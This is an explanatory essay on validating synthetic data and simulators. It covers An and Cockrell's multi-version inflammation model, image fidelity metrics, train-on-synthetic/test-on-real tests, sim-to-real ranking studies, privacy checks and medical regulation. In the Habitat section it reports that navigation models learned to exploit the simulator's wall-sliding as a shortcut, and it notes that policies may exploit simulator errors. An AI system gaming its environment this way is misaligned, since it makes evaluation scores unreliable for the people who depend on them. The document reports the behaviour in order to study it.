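
Cells obey the laws of physics and chemistry, but no one can calculate from those laws how an immune cell will react to a wound. Biologists instead write rules based on experiments, such as "this protein makes that type of cell release more of another protein", and they know these rules are incomplete.

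### Keeping every version that the data allows

An and Cockrell address this by simulating with many versions of the rules at once. They start from a model of inflammation in which individual cells move on a simulated blood vessel wall, sense proteins and release others. The model has 25 rules and 17 molecules, so its assumptions fit in a 25-by-17 matrix. Each of the 425 entries represents how strongly a molecule strengthens or weakens a rule. Most entries start at zero because experiments have not established a connection.

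A zero usually means that no one has looked, and An and Cockrell therefore let the entries change:

1. A search program alters the matrix at random, including the zeros, and runs the simulation.
2. It keeps and recombines the versions that come closest to covering the range of values in real patients. It aims for the whole range, because fitting the average would lose the differences between patients.
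3. Another program explores the neighbourhood of the successful versions to find where they stop agreeing with the data.
4. All the versions that the data can't rule out go into the final set, and each produces artificial patients.

They applied this to 199 trauma patients, 92 of whom developed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous failure of the lungs. In the real measurements, patients with and without the syndrome overlapped heavily. In the simulated courses, the two groups separated during some periods, including some between blood draws.

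This idea is attractive and resembles domain randomization, but fitting the data is weak support for any one version when many different versions fit. Suppose two proteins, A and B, both raise a third, and patients' data show a combined rise of 10 units. One version attributes 9 units to A and 1 to B, and another does the reverse. Both fit the data perfectly, but a drug that blocks A would remove nearly all of the rise in the first version and almost none in the second. These data can't show which version is right, and the effect of a drug is what An and Cockrell want to predict.

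Their own results suggest that this difficulty is real. When they fitted the model to data from burn patients, some entries of the matrix hardly varied between surviving versions. But the surviving values for the least certain entry covered a range of 3.42 out of a possible 4.0, so the data had ruled out very few of its possible values. Combinations of entries may be more tightly limited than single ones, and An and Cockrell say that the set of surviving versions has a visible structure. Still, a few blood samples from each of 199 patients are not enough to determine all 425 numbers.

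The selection may also favour vague versions. A version that can produce almost any course of illness will easily cover the patients' range, so it is hard to rule out. The selection also doesn't show how common each of the versions that pass is among real people. If a network trains on all of them equally, a type of patient who doesn't exist may appear in its training data as often as a common one. An and Cockrell say they follow the spirit of the maximum entropy principle, which favours the description that fits the data while assuming the least beyond it, but acknowledge that they don't apply it formally.

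Randomization is riskier here than in SynthSeg. SynthSeg could randomize brightness without affecting the labels, because a structure's position doesn't depend on its brightness. In the inflammation model, the label is whether the patient's lungs fail, which depends on the rules that vary. A version with wrong rules therefore gives the network wrong labels as well as unusual inputs.

The set of versions is more convincing as a guide to research than as training data. A prediction shared by all the surviving versions doesn't depend on the unknown rules, although the versions could still share an error from the original model. Where they disagree, an experiment could eliminate some of them. For example, doctors could take blood from new patients at the times when the two groups of trauma patients separated and see whether the difference is real.

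An and Cockrell call the benefits hypothetical and say they have no proof yet that such data improves a trained network. More than a year later, the plan in An's slides, *Building around a model* (2024), also included a program that learns in the simulator how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by adjusting several proteins at once. The slides still list acceptance of the method and real-world testing as gaps, and propose testing in large animals next. The diabetes simulator replaced animal trials because researchers had measured the main flows of glucose in people. Most of the inflammation model's matrix has no comparable measurements behind it, so for now the model still needs animal trials.

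## How to test whether generated data is real enough

An and Cockrell have few patient measurements to check their inflammation model against. Most developers have more and can choose among several tests. The tests measure different things, so a dataset can pass one and fail another.

### Likeness to real data

A widely used test for images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained to recognize photographs turns each real and generated image into a list of numbers describing its content. The test then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ (how the numbers vary, separately and together) of the real set, r, and the generated set, g:

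FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image were described by a single number, the formula would reduce to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is that number's standard deviation across images.

A simplified example shows how FID can miss rare cases. Suppose 99% of real scans are healthy, with values around 0, and 1% show a rare disease, with values around 5. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. One generator reproduces the healthy scans perfectly but never produces the disease. Its distance from the real data is 0.016. Another produces both groups in the right proportions but makes every value 0.2 too high. Its distance is 0.04. The first generator gets the better, lower score, although a system could not learn to recognize the disease from its output.

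Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that FID combines realism and variety in one number, and they propose a separate measure for each. Their measure of variety is the share of real samples that have a generated sample nearby. The missing disease would lower that share by only about one percentage point, so a developer who cares about a rare group has to calculate the share for that group alone.

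Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six such pairs of measures, though not FID, on artificial datasets for which they knew the right verdict. Every measure failed many of the checks. None could reliably detect a large difference in one column when many other columns matched. Most of them add up distances over all the columns, so a difference in one has little effect on the total, even if that column records whether a patient survived.

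The scores were also hard to interpret on their own. Naeem and colleagues' realism measure is about 1 for two identical datasets, but it reached about 200 for some that differed. All the measures changed with the number of real samples, and many still did at around 10,000. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of them can establish whether a generator is good, rather than just better than another. Their tests used simple artificial datasets, but a measure that fails on those is unlikely to do better on complicated real data.

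Likeness to real data is also a poor guide to usefulness. SynthSeg's unrealistic brain images would score badly on likeness, yet they trained a very good network. For world models, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark in which visual quality correlated only weakly to moderately with usefulness to robots.

### Training on synthetic data, testing on real data

A more direct test is to train a system on the synthetic data and see how well it does its task on real data. The developer sets some real data aside for testing, fits the generator to the rest, and trains one system on the generator's output. The developer then trains a second system on the same real data that the generator received, and compares the two systems' scores. Without this comparison, a high score for the first system may only mean that the task is easy.

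The generator must never have had access to the test data. Suppose a generator has memorized 1,000 patients and reproduces them almost exactly. If the test set includes some of those patients, a system trained on the generated data will get a high score because it was trained on near-copies of them, but it may do much worse on new patients. Developers also have to keep all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split between training and test data, because two scans of one person are nearly identical. Keeping test data from the generator is harder when it was trained on web data, which may include the public test set.

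Passing a test shows only that generated data is real enough for the task tested. Generated records might preserve the relation between age and survival but lose the relation between a drug's dose and kidney damage, and a test of survival prediction wouldn't reveal the loss. Average accuracy can also hide failures on a rare disease, and the test set may contain too few patients with that disease to measure the detection rate well. If it contains ten and the system detects nine, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

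If all the real data comes from one hospital, the training and test sets both reflect that hospital's practices. A fairer test uses patients from another hospital or, for a robot, a room that nobody used to build the simulator.

### Comparing rankings in simulation and reality

Developers also use simulators to choose between finished systems. For this, the simulator must rank the systems correctly, but the scores it gives them can be wrong. In an invented example, five robot policies attempt the same task in simulation and in reality.

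| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 80% | 52% | 28 points |
| C | 70% | 41% | 29 points |
| D | 60% | 33% | 27 points |
| E | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The ranking is perfect, and the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, is 0.997. However, the simulated scores are about 29 points too high. A factory could use this simulator to choose policy A. But if it required 80% success, A and B would both pass in simulation even though their real success rates are well below 80%.

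Subtracting 29 points would correct all five scores quite well, but it might not work for a sixth policy, particularly one that had learned to exploit an error in the simulator.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found such an error in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator from a public robot navigation competition. They then tested nine navigation models on the same routes in Habitat and on a real robot, for a total of 405 runs in each setting. The real runs took 40.5 hours.

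With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in the Habitat simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that a simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, whereas the real robot stopped. Some models had learned to slide around obstacles as a shortcut.

Kadian and colleagues tried Habitat with and without sliding, and with different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error, and raised the correlation to 0.844. They suspect the random errors didn't help because they differed from the real robot's. The 0.844 is probably somewhat optimistic, since they chose the setting and measured the correlation on the same nine models in the same room. Even with that setting, 5 of the 36 pairs of models were in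 the wrong order on a score that also rewards short routes.

### How well rankings hold up

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a simulator built to compare policies trained on real recordings. Its aim is to rank policies correctly, not to reproduce their exact scores. The paper also proposes a measure that reflects how serious ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the measure takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across all policies. In the example above, swapping A and B would give (8 + 8)/5 = 3.2 points, and swapping D and E would give (13 + 13)/5 = 5.2 points. Ordinary rank correlation would be 0.9 in both cases.

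For six policies on three kinds of task, the average correlation between performance in SIMPLER and in reality was 0.924. The correlation was only 0.308 for a common shortcut, which measures how well each policy predicts the actions in recordings held back from training. The six policies were fairly easy to rank, though, since one came from the start of its training and another from 15% of the way through.

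SIMPLER also matched real-world results under a new condition. In simulation, one policy was very sensitive to the colour of the robot arm, and another was less so. Li and colleagues found the same difference when they wrapped the real arm in gift paper.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two other simulators on five newer policies, using 1,115 real attempts. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results after four kinds of change to the tasks.

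| Simulator | Appearance | Object positions | Wording of instructions | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. A simulator may therefore be suitable for one comparison and useless for another. Chance also matters with only five policies, since a random order would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. REALM's average rose to 0.875 after the researchers briefly trained the policies on its data, which made unfamiliar graphics less of a handicap.

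World models can rank policies too. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a world model's ranking of eight policies closely matched a real leaderboard, and the match improved with more trials. But the scores themselves can be too low or too high. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, scores from a world model based on Google's video generator Veo had a correlation of 0.86 with real results in one comparison but underestimated success. The model that Wang, Syed and colleagues fitted to robot play gave scores slightly higher than the real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on three tasks for simulated scenes made with generative models, with scores close to the real ones.

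Some of these checks provide weaker evidence than they seem to. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six world models, but it compares them with another simulator, so a world model could match that simulator perfectly and share all its errors. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) presents a large benchmark built from videos of real robots, but it compares results with real performance for only three policies on one task.

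### From a ranking to a success rate

Real trials can turn a biased simulator into a source of reliable estimates. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated situations and repeat a few of them on the real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

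If policy A succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated trials, but its success rate is 30 points lower in reality than in simulation across 60 trials run in both, its estimated real success rate is 60%. The method also gives a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability, provided the test situations are a random sample of those the robot will face.

The simulator helps only if it predicts which individual trials will succeed. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, σ², and correlation ρ across trials, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores alone, only when ρ is above 0.5. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still fail this condition, because the ranking depends on average scores.

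Experiments by Badithela and colleagues fit the formula. They tested two policies for picking up and placing objects, with 60 paired trials in each test. At a correlation of 0.72, the method cut the number of real trials needed for an equally precise estimate by over 25%, and at 0.59 it cut the number by over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. Running more simulations can't make the range arbitrarily narrow, because the correction comes from a limited number of real trials.

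### Memorization and privacy

A generator that exactly copied the patient records it was trained on would score very well on any measure of similarity to them, but it would also reveal the patients' data. A generative model fitted to personal records carries this privacy risk, and a simulator that contains scans of real people may too, but a simulator built only from published rules and statistics does not.

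One test compares each generated record with the records used in training and with an equal number of held-back records from similar people. If the model has memorized nothing, the closest match should come from the training records about half the time. If the figure is 80%, the model is probably reproducing individuals. Because the figure is an average, a few copied records can still go unnoticed, especially those of patients with rare diseases, who are also the easiest to recognize.

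Another test simulates an attacker who receives the generated data and some real records, and tries to guess which of the real records the generator learned from. It is reassuring if the attacker does no better than chance, but a better attacker might succeed later.

With differential privacy, developers add measured noise during training to guarantee that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. For ε = 10, it is about 22,000, which guarantees very little, so a claim of differential privacy is of little use without the value of ε. The noise also tends to blur rare cases first, and these may be the ones a researcher needs.

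Only 30% of the health-data studies that Miletic and Sariyar reviewed reported any measure of privacy. About 6% used differential privacy, often without giving its settings.

### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

Engineers usually divide simulator checks into verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. For the thrown balls, it should give 10.2 m at 10 m/s, which is the result of the formula without air resistance. Validation compares the simulator's result with reality. The real ball lands at 9.2 m, so this simulator fails validation even though it passes verification. A developer who then adds the correction factor of 0.9 needs new throws to validate it, because the corrected simulator will match the throw used to calculate the factor. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong the answer could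 be. If the factor could lie anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92, a throw at 20 m/s would land between 35.9 and 37.5 m.

How much testing is enough depends on the use. V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard for medical devices, requires more evidence when the risk is higher. Developers first state the decision that the model will inform. The risk depends on how heavily that decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The diabetes simulator needs less evidence when it screens insulin programs before a supervised human trial than it would if it replaced the trial.

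The FDA took a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on computational models in applications for medical devices. It applies to models built on physics or biological mechanisms but not to standalone machine learning, so it doesn't cover how to validate a generative model of patient records.

Regulators have since addressed data for AI in more general terms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs. Much like V&V 40, it links the evidence to the risk, and it also calls for relevant and reliable training data. Neither document specifies how realistic synthetic data must be.

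A system meant for high-stakes use needs a very large number of real trials to show that it is safe enough. If it completes n independent real trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 uses therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Few developers can run 30,000 real trials, so they have to rely most heavily on simulation for high-stakes systems, where an error in the simulator would do the most harm.

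### When faults become visible

An and Cockrell argue that bias or gaps in molecular data generated by a fitted model will not become evident until the trained network fails in use, because nobody knows what the data should look like. They say researchers can check a simulator beforehand by discarding any version that the patient data contradicts. They exempt images and text, which people can inspect, but inspection isn't always reliable, as the radiologists who couldn't tell generated mammograms from real ones show.

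A developer can train a network on generated protein measurements and test it on real measurements from held-back patients before any doctor uses it. If the generator has left out a common type of patient, the network will probably do badly on that type, and the developer can find the fault in time.

The claim is more convincing when data are this scarce. Holding back a fifth of the 199 trauma patients would leave about 40 for testing, about 18 of them with the lung syndrome. If a network identified 16 of the 18, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. A fault affecting one patient in 50 would probably go unnoticed, and measures of likeness are least dependable with so few samples.

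But scarce data makes a simulator just as hard to validate. An and Cockrell (2024), in *A design specification for Critical Illness Digital Twins (CIDTs) to cure sepsis*, acknowledge that validation is complicated when "one does not actually know what the computational model is being compared against". Their set of model versions that fit the data could be so broad that almost no new patient would contradict it. A stricter test would have the simulator predict a range for each new patient's protein levels before doctors measure them. About 90% of the measurements should fall within the 90% ranges, which should be clearly narrower than the spread among all patients.

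Because a simulator is built from separate rules, it allows checks that a fitted model doesn't. Biologists can test a single rule in the laboratory without needing more patients, for example by blocking one protein and measuring how much of another the cells release.

A simulator's faults can go unnoticed even when people are able to inspect it. Habitat's sliding was a deliberate feature, common in other simulators too, and researchers had already run a competition with it. Kadian and colleagues discovered how much it mattered only after trained models had failed on a real robot. Being able to inspect the simulator helped afterwards, when they could trace the failure to that one setting and switch it off.
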